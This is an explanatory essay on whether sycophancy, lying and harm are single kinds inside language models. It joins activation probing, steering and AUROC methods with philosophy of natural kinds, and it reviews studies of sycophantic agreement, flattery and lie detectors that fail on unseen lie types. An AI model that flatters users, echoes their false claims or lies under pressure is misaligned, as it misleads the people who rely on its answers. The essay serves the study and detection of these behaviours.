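# Whether sycophancy, lying and harm are single kinds inside language models: the evidence from split representations

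## The categories and how a split inside a model is measured

A user tells a chatbot that 18 minus 12 is 5 and asks what it thinks. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, and the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. Here it replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." This invented example comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which counts both the flattery and the repeated falsehood as sycophancy. It is harder to tell whether a general tendency to please the user produced both, or whether they came from largely separate processes inside the model.

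"Lying" and "harm" raise the same question. Several groups have recorded the numbers a model computes while producing a reply and searched them for patterns linked to each behaviour. Some found different patterns for behaviours that share a name, which is called a split. Others found something that the behaviours have in common. Either result depends on what the researchers counted as sycophancy, lying or harm, and on how they compared the patterns.

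### What the words cover

According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the popular definition of sycophancy comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who describe it as a model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This fits the wrong sum but does not obviously fit "You are brilliant", which makes no claim about the subtraction. Researchers have since used the word more broadly. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found 44 on models giving up a correct answer in favour of a user's error, 12 on praise of the user's abilities or work, and others on validating feelings, slanting the evidence or leaving out criticism. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but any two of them were likely to disagree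 about what counts as sycophancy.

Vennemeyer and colleagues work with three narrower terms. Sycophantic agreement means that the model echoes a user's false claim although it gives the right answer to a neutral question. Without the neutral question, a model that cannot subtract would count as sycophantic when it echoed a wrong answer to a subtraction problem. Genuine agreement means that the model echoes a true claim. Sycophantic praise means exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not the user's claim is right, and the definition does not separate deserved compliments from undeserved ones. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a later paper by the same group, distinguishes agreement, which concerns whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which concerns how favourably the model rates the position or the person.

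Lying needs a similar comparison, between what a model states and what it would state if asked plainly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. It describes this as broader than everyday usage, which typically also requires an intention to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes that intention in its definition, but builds it into the test scenarios instead of checking for it in each case. Both definitions exclude honest mistakes. For example, a model has lied if it names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but Sydney when its instructions reward misleading the customer. If it names Sydney in every setting, it is only mistaken.

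Identifying a lie then depends on what the model believes. Whether language models believe things in the human sense is disputed, so Ren and colleagues treat the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, provided the answer stays consistent over repeated and related questions. This stand-in can fail. Cooney and colleagues describe a model trained by its developers to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared neutral answers with answers under pressure and then had a second model review the candidate lies, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

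The categories also overlap. The reply about 18 minus 12 is a lie under Cooney and colleagues' definition if the model holds that the answer is 6. Hopkins and colleagues included sycophantic answers among their attempts to elicit lies, but the reviewing model often classified these answers as not lies.

Harm is a different sort of category because in practice researchers define it by a list. HarmBench, a set of about 400 prompts meant to elicit harmful replies, sorts them into seven topics: cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists twelve hazards. *HarmProfile* (2026) has fifteen top-level categories and 57 subcategories. The lists divide harm differently. For example, bad medical or financial advice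 has its own category in *AILuminate* but not in HarmBench. Most of these tests measure whether the model complied or refused. This is a fact about the model's behaviour, not about the request, but the word "safety" makes it easy to confuse the two.

### One score, one fix

Despite this variety, sycophancy, lying and harm are each usually reduced to a single score. The MASK benchmark uses P(Lie), the proportion of test cases on which a model lies. Ghosh and colleagues give a system an overall grade from Poor to Excellent, along with a separate grade for each hazard, and they defend the overall grade as something non-experts can act on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 over the previous version, and it summarized Claude Opus 5's handling of dangerous single messages as a rate of harmless responses. A single score lets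 readers compare two models or two versions of one model, and a ranking needs something like it.

A single sycophancy score may combine behaviours that do not vary together. Ye and colleagues point to two sycophancy benchmarks with conflicting results. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in when the user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model in its comparison. ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Both rankings could be right if the benchmarks measure different behaviours.

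Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found something similar for harm. They took the HarmBench results of 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages five datasets into one safety score. If a single tendency to refuse drove the results, a statistical model that gives each language model one ability should predict which prompts it passes. Statistical models with separate abilities for different sorts of prompt predicted held-out results clearly better. The finding covers only those 81 models and their outputs. Two behaviours could vary separately in the outputs and still share mechanisms inside the model, so these results don't settle the question about the 18 minus 12 reply.

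Interventions often lump different behaviors together too. Someone who wants to reduce sycophancy collects examples, labels them "sycophantic" or "not", and trains or adjusts the model against the label. The intervention then targets whatever the sycophantic examples have in common, along with whatever most of them happen to contain. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that earlier researchers had successfully steered "sycophancy" this way without distinguishing agreement from praise.

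### Recording and reading activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to it:

h(next layer) = h + a + m

Here h is the list as it enters the layer, a is what the layer's attention heads bring in from earlier tokens, and m is what a small network in the same layer computes from the result. The values in the list at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, the list at the end of a sentence carries information about the whole sentence, and researchers often record it there.

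Real lists run to thousands of numbers. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a researcher records four replies from a tiny model. The two flattering replies give the activations (5, 1) and (3, 3). The two plain replies give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The difference in means is

w = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

which here is (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0). This w is a direction: moving along it takes the activations from where plain replies sit, on average, to where flattering ones sit. To score any reply, the researcher multiplies its activations by w, number by number, and adds up the products, an operation written h·w. The flattering replies score 15 and 9, and the plain ones score 3 each.

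A linear probe does the same job with a direction that it learns. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p reads as the probability that the behaviour is present. Training adjusts w and the offset b until p is high on the labelled positive examples and low on the rest. Difference in means has nothing to adjust; it only averages. Some probes are not linear. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks that take in a question, a model's reply and a summary of the activations behind the reply, and give out a verdict of honest or lie.

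The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose the tiny model gives four new replies, and the flattering ones score 15 and 9 while the plain ones score 12 and 3. The flattering reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a flattering and a plain reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. Hopkins and colleagues prefer AUROC to plain accuracy because accuracy depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. In this example, a cut-off of 8 wrongly flags the plain reply that scores 12, and a cut-off of 14 misses the flattering reply that scores 9, but the ranking is the same for both.

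To test transfer, a researcher fits a probe on one subtype, such as flattery, and uses it without refitting to score replies of another, such as sycophantic agreement. Researchers can also test a steering direction for transfer by making it from examples of one subtype and checking whether it changes another.

### Comparing and changing directions

Given two directions, say one for flattery and one for sycophantic agreement, cosine similarity measures how closely they align:

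cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The flattery direction was (3, 0). If the direction for sycophantic agreement came out as (3, 4), whose length is 5, the cosine would be 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6, a partial overlap. If it came out as (0, 4), the cosine would be 0 and the two would be at right angles. Two directions that point the same way have a cosine of 1, however long or short they are.

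So far the researcher has only read the model's activations. Steering changes them while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. With α = 1, a plain reply at (1, 1) moves to (4, 1), among the flattering replies. The researcher then lets the model continue writing and compares how often it flatters with and without the change on the same prompts.

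Projecting out removes a direction instead of adding it. With u standing for w scaled to length 1, the operation is

h̃ = h − (h·u)u

In the tiny model, u is (1, 0), so projecting it out always sets the first number to 0. The flattering and plain replies then both end up at (0, 1) and (0, 3), so they can no longer be told apart. To project out several directions, researchers first convert them into a perpendicular set, then subtract the activations' component along each.

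### Three signs of a split

Researchers who report a split usually rely on one or more of three findings, including low cosine similarity and failed transfer. Low cosine similarity is the easiest to obtain. Researchers compute a direction for each subtype and find that the directions are far from parallel, perhaps only in some layers. Transfer fails when a detector does well on the subtype it was trained on but its score falls towards 0.5 (chance) on another subtype of the same category.

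Measuring selective steering takes more work, because the researcher must also track behaviours other than the target, called bystanders. Suppose that steering towards flattery raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 40%, while sycophantic agreement rises from 2% to 4%. The target moved by 30 percentage points and the bystander by 2, a ratio of 15. Vennemeyer and colleagues use this ratio, dividing by the change in the most affected bystander, or by one point if that change is smaller, so that a tiny side effect can't produce a huge ratio. They count a layer as selective if the target moves by at least 3 points and by at least three times the bystander's change. Projecting out a direction provides a cross-check. If a direction for sycophantic agreement still picks out its examples after the researcher removes the flattery direction, the detection did not depend on flattery. How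 much these tests show about the mechanism that produces the behaviour is a separate question.

A detector tested on one subtype may miss another. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on replies from models instructed to deceive. With all the available data and access, the detectors' AUROC averaged 0.99 on that type of lie. It averaged 0.67 on types they had not seen, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has stated a harmful purpose, and on one type it fell to about chance for two of the models. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model to answer whether it had lied, instead of using a linear probe. It reached 0.95 on the lie types in its training and between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others. An auditor who had seen only the higher figures would have trusted these detectors far too much.

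A fix for sycophancy can miss some forms of it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues observe that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, whose questions concern advice and personal conflicts. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that an intervention that targets agreement in general may also suppress genuine agreement, making the model less willing to confirm, for example, that 18 minus 12 is 6.

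## When a split shows that a category is not a kind

Even if flattery and sycophantic agreement clearly show all three signs of a split and come from separate processes inside the model, it may not follow that "sycophancy" is one word for two different things. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about inferences of this form, mostly with examples from psychology, medicine and mineralogy. Most of them accept that separate processes sometimes show that a category is not a kind, but they disagree about when.

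### Kinds, clusters and jade

People can group things for almost any reason. "Things in the top kitchen drawer" is a usable category, but someone who pulls out three sharp objects has little reason to expect the fourth to be sharp. By contrast, if a few pure samples of copper melt at 1,085 °C, the next one will too. Philosophers call categories like copper natural kinds, or just kinds. Their members are alike in enough ways, for a common reason, that people can expect findings about some to hold for the rest.

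Every copper atom has 29 protons, but few categories in biology and psychology are that neat. Dogs usually have four legs, for example, but a dog that loses one is still a dog. From the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account of kinds that allows for exceptions. He called these kinds "homeostatic property clusters". *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* (Taylor, 2018) explains that members of such a kind tend to share a cluster of properties, though any one member may lack some of them, and that a mechanism, usually a causal one, generates the properties and so explains why they keep occurring together.

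Diseases fit this account well. According to de Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, what goes wrong in the patient's body explains why certain symptoms, biological signs, responses to treatment and outcomes tend to occur together. A doctor who recognizes the disease from a few symptoms can therefore predict the others, and a patient can have the disease without having every symptom.

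Boyd's account has had wide support, and Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) list philosophers of biology and the social sciences who adopted it. Some philosophers, however, doubt that every kind needs a mechanism. In *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, Onishi and Serpico (2021) report one such objection, from Matthew Slater, that elementary particles have stable clusters of properties although no causal mechanism plausibly maintains them. But for a behaviour such as lying, a common cause is the obvious candidate for what could hold the category together.

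Jade is the standard example of a category without a common cause. Samples of jade are similar in colour and hardness, but they belong to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with dissimilar molecular structures. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used jade to show what goes wrong when one word covers two kinds. Suppose millions of green samples support the claim that jade is green, but all of them turn out to be jadeite. They are excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, so half of the claim about jade is untested.

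Kim argues that confirmation would be far too easy if we could gather evidence about any category in this way. A thousand black ravens would support the claim that everything that is either a raven or a swan is black. That claim implies that swans are black, so observing ravens would confirm something about swans.

Any category can be divided in two, so a split counts against a kind only when a finding about one half gives no reason to expect the same of the other half. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but "emeralds are green" is still one claim, and it doesn't need separate evidence for each group. Kim argues that the two groups resemble each other in the respects that matter, so a sample from one is good evidence about the other. For minerals, the respect that matters is microstructure, because it determines most of their other properties.

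Jade is a disjunctive category. A stone is jade if it is either jadeite or nephrite, and nothing deeper unites the two minerals. Kim sees no need for a scientific theory of jade in addition to the theories of jadeite and nephrite. He does not propose that people stop using the word. English speakers share criteria for calling a stone jade, and these work well enough in a jeweller's shop.

Many philosophers believe that pain has different physical bases in different animals. If they are right, Kim argued, pain is like jade in not being a scientific kind. Evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make human beings anxious would not be a reason to expect anxiety in a creature whose brain works quite differently. There could be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptilian pain, but no theory of pain in general. Ned Block had already objected that theories of single species leave out what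 makes the pains of dogs and people all pains. Kim answered that they share a pattern of causes and effects, but denied that this makes pain a scientific kind. *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, rejects his conclusion that differences in physical basis prevent psychological categories from being scientific kinds.

### The rule that separate mechanisms mean separate kinds

Kim's argument concerns differences between creatures. A separate problem arises when researchers find two mechanisms behind one category within the same individual. According to Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), neuroscientists commonly assume, but rarely state, that if a supposed kind depends on two distinct mechanisms, it is really two kinds, one for each mechanism.

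The best-known application concerns memory. A patient, H.M., had life-threatening epileptic seizures, and he consented to experimental surgery in which surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He could still read and write, learn new skills and remember much of his childhood, and his IQ did not fall. But he permanently lost the ability to retain new facts and events. Craver sets out the usual argument from such cases in five steps:

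1. Memory for facts and events (declarative memory) and memory for skills (procedural memory) can fail independently.
2. If two things can fail independently, they depend on distinct mechanisms.
3. So declarative and procedural memory depend on distinct mechanisms.
4. A single kind does not depend on two distinct mechanisms.
5. So declarative and procedural memory are distinct kinds of memory.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1, 2 or 4. Craver mentions David Plaut's argument against step 2, which is that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even though both depend on the same neural network. Craver is more interested in step 4, the rule, because an argument of the same form leads to a conclusion he finds hard to believe.

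That argument comes from the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. A circle looks larger when small circles surround it than when large circles do. Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues found that when people reach for a poker chip in the middle of such a display, their finger and thumb open by the right amount despite the illusion. After carbon monoxide poisoning damaged her brain, a patient known as DF could not recognize shapes by sight, but she could put a letter through a mail slot without error. Conscious recognition and visual guidance of the hand therefore seem to depend on distinct mechanisms. Ramachandran concluded that no single thing in the brain corresponds to the self, and that the sense of being one unified self is an illusion.

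Craver replies that the rule in step 4 would eliminate far too many kinds. A mouse contains innumerable distinct mechanisms, yet we still treat mice as a kind, along with frogs, hearts and solar systems. He distinguishes things from activities so that he can keep the conclusion about memory without giving up mice and selves. A mouse includes all the parts inside it, whether or not they have anything to do with one another. An activity, such as learning to ride a bicycle, includes only the parts that help to explain it, and some of these parts have no role in remembering a date. He therefore thinks the rule can hold for activities but usually fails for complex things. Sycophancy and lying are activities, so the rule could apply to them, but it would be much less plausible for a whole model or its character.

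Even with activities, Craver does not think that distinct mechanisms are enough to justify a split. Either kidney can fail while the other keeps working, but both do the same job in the same way, so there are not two kinds of blood filtering. He also imagines an activity that needs two separable mechanisms, neither of which does anything intelligible without the other. It might be better not to split that activity. For a split, he requires that the two supposed kinds also differ in their surroundings or history, meaning what triggers them, what they are for, or how they came about.

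Declarative and procedural memory meet this condition. People form declarative memories when they encounter facts or live through events, and use them in conversation and reminiscence. They form procedural memories by doing things. Procedural memory also appeared earlier in evolution, since even sea slugs have it. Someone who finds two mechanisms behind sycophancy could look for a similar difference, such as whether flattery and agreement with false claims arise in different conversations.

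Even so, the argument's conclusion is only that declarative and procedural memory are distinct kinds *of memory*. Craver reports that neuroscientists usually think the old category lumped two things together, but the five steps alone do not rule out that both belong to one broader kind, as long as something unites memory in general.

### Counting mechanisms

To apply the rule, a researcher has to know how many mechanisms there are. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argued that causal facts alone do not settle this, because convention plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Onishi and Serpico use mental disorders to show why the count matters. If schizophrenia turned out to rest on two kinds of mechanism, researchers following the rule would split it into two disorders.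 If major and minor depression turned out to rest on one, researchers following a companion rule would merge them.

Much of the difficulty comes from how detailed the description of a mechanism is. A coffee grinder and a pepper mill have the same mechanism if the description is "a handle turns a toothed part that crushes what falls into it". If the description also includes the size and shape of the teeth, they have different mechanisms. Neither description is wrong. The first is better for explaining why both jam, but ordering spare parts requires the second.

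The same disease can also look like one kind or several, depending on which part of its history a doctor considers. Onishi and Serpico give HIV infection as a case in which several causes lead to one disease mechanism, and tertiary syphilis as a case in which one cause leads to several mechanisms. Someone trying to prevent HIV infection has reason to separate the routes by which people catch it, but someone treating it can often group patients together because they all have the same virus. Similarly, a developer trying to prevent sycophancy in a language model might group behaviours by what encouraged them in training, while someone building a detector would group them by what happens in the model as it writes.

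Some groupings are still better than others for a given purpose. Once the doctor has settled on treatment as the purpose, whether one drug works on both groups of patients is a matter of fact. Craver has a narrower worry, that Boyd's account may depend too much on convention to objectively settle scientists' disagreements about what the kinds are. Taylor grants that the account is poorly suited to settling such disagreements, but thinks it can still correctly describe what kinds are in general.

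Another response is to drop the requirement that each kind have a single mechanism. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) treats disorders as kinds that rest on networks of mutually reinforcing mechanisms at several levels. If this account is right, a researcher who wanted to split depression would have to show that two mechanisms behind it run separately, not only that both exist.

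### Emotions and concepts

In disputes over emotion and over concepts, both sides accept that the members of a category differ but disagree about whether it is a kind. In 1997 the philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that the states people call emotions are too different for one scientific psychology to cover them all, and he proposed that psychologists stop using the word. Louis Charland replied that all emotions are felt evaluations. To be afraid of a dog, for example, is to feel that it is dangerous. He also held that some reliable generalizations cover emotional behaviour, though he admitted that there are few. Griffiths answered that felt evaluations are such a broad category that researchers will naturally look for distinct processes within it.

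Edouard Machery made a similar case about concepts, the mental representations people use to sort and think about things. Psychologists have proposed that a concept of dogs is a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), a set of exemplars (memories of particular dogs), or a theory (information about why dogs are as they are). Machery argued in 2009 that people have all three and that each is a kind, but that they have too little in common for concepts to be a kind as well. He recommended that psychologists drop the term "concept".

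Daniel Weiskopf agreed that prototypes, exemplars and theories are each a kind, but argued that they are varieties of a larger kind, concepts. He pointed to properties that all concepts share. For example, they combine, as "wooden" and "spoon" combine into "wooden spoon", and people store them in long-term memory. Machery accepted both points but denied that they were enough to make concepts a single kind. He said the three varieties probably have different functions in combination, and that people probably store and retrieve them by different rules. Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira offered more shared properties, but Machery replied that these supported only a few generalizations, whereas a kind must support many.

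Other philosophers agreed with Machery that concepts split but disagreed about how. In *Splitting Concepts* (2006), Gualtiero Piccinini and Sam Scott argued that psychologists may need different representations, which the mind processes independently, to explain different phenomena or responses to different kinds of category. They left it to future research to decide whether either argument was sound. In a 2009 draft, *Two Kinds of Concept*, Piccinini separated the concepts behind language from those that work without it, but thought it premature to abandon the word "concept". Nobody yet knows how many generalizations cover all concepts, or how many are needed to keep the word, since a single important one might be enough. Piccinini also warned that two systems in the mind might operate independently and still use concepts of the same kind. As with the kidneys, a further argument is needed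 to show that the kinds differ.

Taylor traces these stalemates to a vagueness in Boyd's account, which both sides rely on. Boyd requires members of a kind to share many properties, but does not specify how many, or how closely the properties must match. Weiskopf accepts a broad similarity, Machery insists on a detailed one, and Boyd's account does not settle which of them is right. Taylor therefore proposes looking at research practice to see whether the properties that all members share support successful predictions and explanations.

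Taylor's test case for emotion is research on lambs. The broad idea that emotions are evaluations of a situation gave researchers a reason to expect emotional reactions in lambs, but the experiments tested narrower predictions. A sudden event should startle the animal and raise its heart rate, and an unfamiliar one should make it turn to look, with a variable heart rate. The results supported both. So the broad category was useful mainly as a background assumption, and most of the clear successes came from categories within it. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether emotion is a kind, and he concludes the same about concepts. Even if some cases have no answer, his test is practical. A category such as lying is worth keeping if findings about lies in general predict something that findings about each type of lie would not.

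### Four results that people call a split

A researcher who reports a split has found a difference between two things that others have grouped, or might group, together. This can happen in at least four ways, and only one of them is direct evidence against the category.

One word may cover unrelated kinds. "Jade", for example, refers to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Similarly, a weed is any plant that grows where a gardener doesn't want it. Dandelions and couch grass are both weeds in a lawn, but a weedkiller for broad-leaved plants kills the dandelions and leaves the couch grass standing. No feature of the plants themselves makes them weeds, so there was little reason to expect one chemical to kill them all.

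Petrol and diesel engines also differ, but they are types of one broader kind. A petrol engine lights its fuel with a spark, and a diesel engine lights it with air heated by compression, so new spark plugs may fix a petrol engine but not a diesel. Both engines burn fuel inside a cylinder to push a piston, though, and a mechanic who understands how one does this already understands a good deal about the other.

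In other cases the researcher has separated two parts or stages of a single mechanism. A washing machine has a motor that turns the drum and a pump that drains the water, and either can work when the other is broken. By step 2 of the argument about memory, the motor and pump are distinct mechanisms, but they are not two ways of washing clothes, because a normal wash needs both. Lying might be similar, since a liar has to keep track of what is true and also say something else, and these two steps could leave different traces.

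The remaining possibility is that the researcher has separated a category from its look-alike. Salt and sugar are both white and granular, but dissolving them in water tells them apart, because only salt water conducts electricity well. This test does not divide sugar into two kinds. Vennemeyer and colleagues examined a similar difference, between sycophantic and genuine agreement. In both cases the model tells the user "you're right", and it may well process the two differently. If it does, that would not show whether sycophantic agreement belongs with sycophantic praise, because genuine agreement is not a form of sycophancy.

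A good test for telling two things apart would distinguish dandelions from couch grass, petrol engines from diesels, a pump from a motor, and salt from sugar. A researcher needs other evidence to find out which sort of split the test has found. If one instance of the behaviour normally needs both mechanisms, they are likely to be parts of a whole. If each can produce a complete instance without the other, they are either unrelated kinds or species of a genus, depending on whether there is a genus that includes both.

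### What a genus needs beyond its species

A category is more than a list of types only if all its members share something that unites them. Spark plugs, for example, can't be what unites petrol and diesel engines, because diesel engines don't have them.

A feature that the two engines share cannot make them a kind of their own if other things have it too, though it may be a sign of some wider category. Both engines have metal parts, for example, but so do kettles and bicycles. The same problem affects one of Weiskopf's points about concepts. People store concepts in long-term memory, but they also store other things there, such as memories of particular events, so being in long-term memory does little to distinguish concepts.

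Weeds meet both conditions but are not a genus. Every weed grows where a gardener does not want it, and no other plant does, but this does not explain how weeds grow or what kills them. Jade also meets both conditions, through the property of being either jadeite or nephrite, which all jade has and nothing else has. Any category can meet them if a list of its species counts as a single property. A third condition is therefore needed, that the shared feature must explain how the members behave.

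Burning fuel inside a cylinder to push a piston satisfies all three conditions. Petrol and diesel engines both do it, whereas electric motors burn no fuel and steam engines burn theirs outside the cylinder. It explains why petrol and diesel engines both need air, produce exhaust, and stop when their air intake is blocked. This last fact suggests that we can test for a genus directly by interfering with the feature its members supposedly share and seeing whether all of them change while non-members do not.

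A genus can meet these conditions even if its species differ greatly. A repair that works only on petrol engines is no evidence against the genus "engine", since petrol engines depend partly on parts that other engines lack. Similarly, an intervention that reduces flattery but not sycophantic agreement would show that flattery depends partly on something that sycophantic agreement doesn't, but the two could still have something in common.

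The conditions are also compatible with Boyd's allowance for exceptions. Members of a kind can vary in their observable properties, as a three-legged dog does, provided that something they share explains why the properties cluster. That could be a network of mechanisms, as in the account of psychiatric disorders. The third condition is usually the hardest to apply, because how much a shared feature explains depends on the level of detail. Machery, for example, conceded that all concepts combine but denied that they all combine in the same way. Defenders of a disputed genus have to show that the shared feature predicts something about a species that nobody has yet examined.

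A split inside a language model has four possible interpretations. A word such as "sycophancy" or "harm" may cover several different things, as "jade" does. It may name one kind with subtypes, if some feature meets the three conditions. The measurement may have produced the split. For example, a probe that has picked up an accidental pattern in its training examples can fail on other lies even if all lies share a mechanism, and then step 3 of the memory argument has no support. Or whether the category is a single kind may depend on the component and the model, much as Kim expected theories of pain to hold for one species at a time.

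## The case that sycophancy is several things

If "sycophancy", like "jade", names more than one thing, different processes should produce the flattery and the wrong sum in "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5". Vennemeyer and colleagues have the strongest evidence for this, which they reported in a September 2025 paper and later revised. They tested five chat models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They conclude that behaviours with the same label need not share a mechanism, and that sycophancy is better described as a family of behaviours, each needing its own measure and its own fix.

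### The grid, the filter and the scripted replies

Each example in the study has a user's claim, a model's reply and a correct answer. Whether the reply matches the claim, and whether it is true, gives four cells:

| | The reply is true | The reply is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The reply matches the user's claim** | Genuine agreement: the user says 18 − 12 is 6, and so does the model | Sycophantic agreement: the user says 5, and so does the model |
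| **The reply differs from the user's claim** | Correct disagreement: the user says 5, the model says 6 | Incorrect disagreement: the user says 6, the model says 5 |

An example counts only if the model knows the answer. In the revised paper, the right answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely one when nobody suggests an answer, and it must appear in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies. The first version also capped the model's overall uncertainty and required the right answer to keep its lead when the researchers reworded the question. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not present this filter as a definition of knowledge.

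The examples come from nine datasets. One has 8,000 sums with one- and two-digit numbers. The other eight have about 4,000 rows each and cover which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and general claims, both true and counterfactual. Two of the eight are negated versions of the city and translation sets. Vennemeyer and colleagues adapted all eight from a collection that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had used to study how models represent truth and falsehood.

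The researchers, not the model, wrote the praise, which compliments the user and comes before the answer. They varied the wording so that a detector could not succeed by spotting a single word, and added control phrases that resemble praise without being flattering, such as "That's a passable question". To make the praise clearly undeserved, they introduced the user as, for example, a maths professor at the California Institute of Technology, who would not merit being called brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18. Praise appears with both true and false claims, so it doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

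Vennemeyer and colleagues then recorded the residual stream at the marker that closes the reply and calculated a difference in means for each behaviour. They chose this position after comparing it with ten earlier ones in LLaMA-3.3-70B. At the closing marker, the directions detected the behaviours with an average AUROC of 0.98, and the direction from arithmetic had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the direction from general claims. Two tokens earlier, the AUROC was 0.62 and the cosine similarity was slightly negative. So the signal at the closing marker carries over, to a fair extent, from arithmetic to general claims.

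### Where the directions part

Most of the detailed results concern Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. To compare two behaviours at a given layer, Vennemeyer and colleagues found the main direction that each behaviour's directions shared across all nine datasets, then calculated the cosine between the two main directions. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical from layer 2 to layer 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 35 onwards. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a cosine below 0.2 in every layer.

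Detection followed the same course. In the early layers, a direction could separate agreement from disagreement but not sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. The AUROC for separating the two kinds of agreement rose above 0.97 between layers 20 and 30. In LLaMA-3.3-70B, the early-layer detector misclassified 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine, and the late-layer detector misclassified 749. Praise was separable by layer 8 in Qwen3-30B. The other models, including GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same overall pattern.

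When the researchers projected out the directions for sycophantic agreement, the AUROC for detecting it dropped to between 0.44 and 0.55, about chance. Removing the directions for praise didn't change the AUROC, and removing those for genuine agreement lowered it only in roughly the first ten layers, where the two kinds of agreement still overlap. Subtracting one direction leaves any direction at right angles to it unchanged, so the cosines already predicted most of this outcome, and the test is a less independent check than it seems.

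### Steering, and a problem of floors and ceilings

Directions can differ without affecting what a model writes, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested them by steering. In the revised paper, steering for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.63 percentage points and the other two by at most 1.02. The separation was weaker in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Steering for praise there changed praise by 38.75 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.89, the largest side effect in points. The largest side effect relative to the intended change came from steering for genuine agreement in the same model, which changed genuine agreement by 7.55 points and another behaviour by 2.20. In Qwen3-30B, steering was still selective after the researchers projected out the directions for the other two behaviours.

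The first version of the paper presented praise in LLaMA-3.1-8B as the cleanest separation, with an average ratio of 36.8, but 38.75 against 7.89 is a ratio of only about 5. The first version averaged the ratios of individual layers and set the minimum side effect at about a hundredth of a point, so a few layers with almost no side effect could have raised the average a lot. The revised paper raises that minimum to one point, which makes this much less likely, so its smaller ratios are safer to quote.

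A more serious problem affects the two kinds of agreement. Because of the filter, the unsteered model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement up from about 0% and genuine agreement down from its maximum. If both depended on a single readiness to agree, turning it up would increase agreement with false claims but not with true ones, because the model already accepts all the true ones. Turning it down would reduce agreement with true claims, but agreement with false claims would have almost no room to fall. In both tests, a shared mechanism would look like two separate ones.

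Steering towards praise avoids this problem. Sycophantic agreement started near zero and had plenty of room to rise, but it hardly did in the Qwen models. The praise score is limited, however, because in the revised paper the researchers made the model complete the phrase "you are ..." and had a classifier judge the adjective. The score therefore measures how flattering the model is when it has to describe the user, not whether it would volunteer a compliment.

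Outside benchmarks are a better test of the two kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues used TruthfulQA and, in the revised paper, SYCON-Bench. The TruthfulQA questions invite popular misconceptions. In one, the user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. Before any steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of 2,451 cases and with a true claim in about 6%, so steering could raise or lower either rate.

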